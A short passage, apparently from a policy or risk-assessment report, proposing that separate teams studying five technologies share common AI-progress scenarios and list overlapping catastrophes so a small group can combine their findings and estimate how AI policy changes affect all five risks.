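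The two approaches can be combined if the separate studies use the same assumptions about AI. Each team could estimate the risk from its technology if AI progress stalls, if it continues at a moderate pace, and if AI does most scientific research by 2040. Each team could also list the catastrophes that involve another of the five technologies. A small group could then remove the overlaps, look for weaknesses that several teams had found, and calculate how a change in AI policy would affect all five risks.
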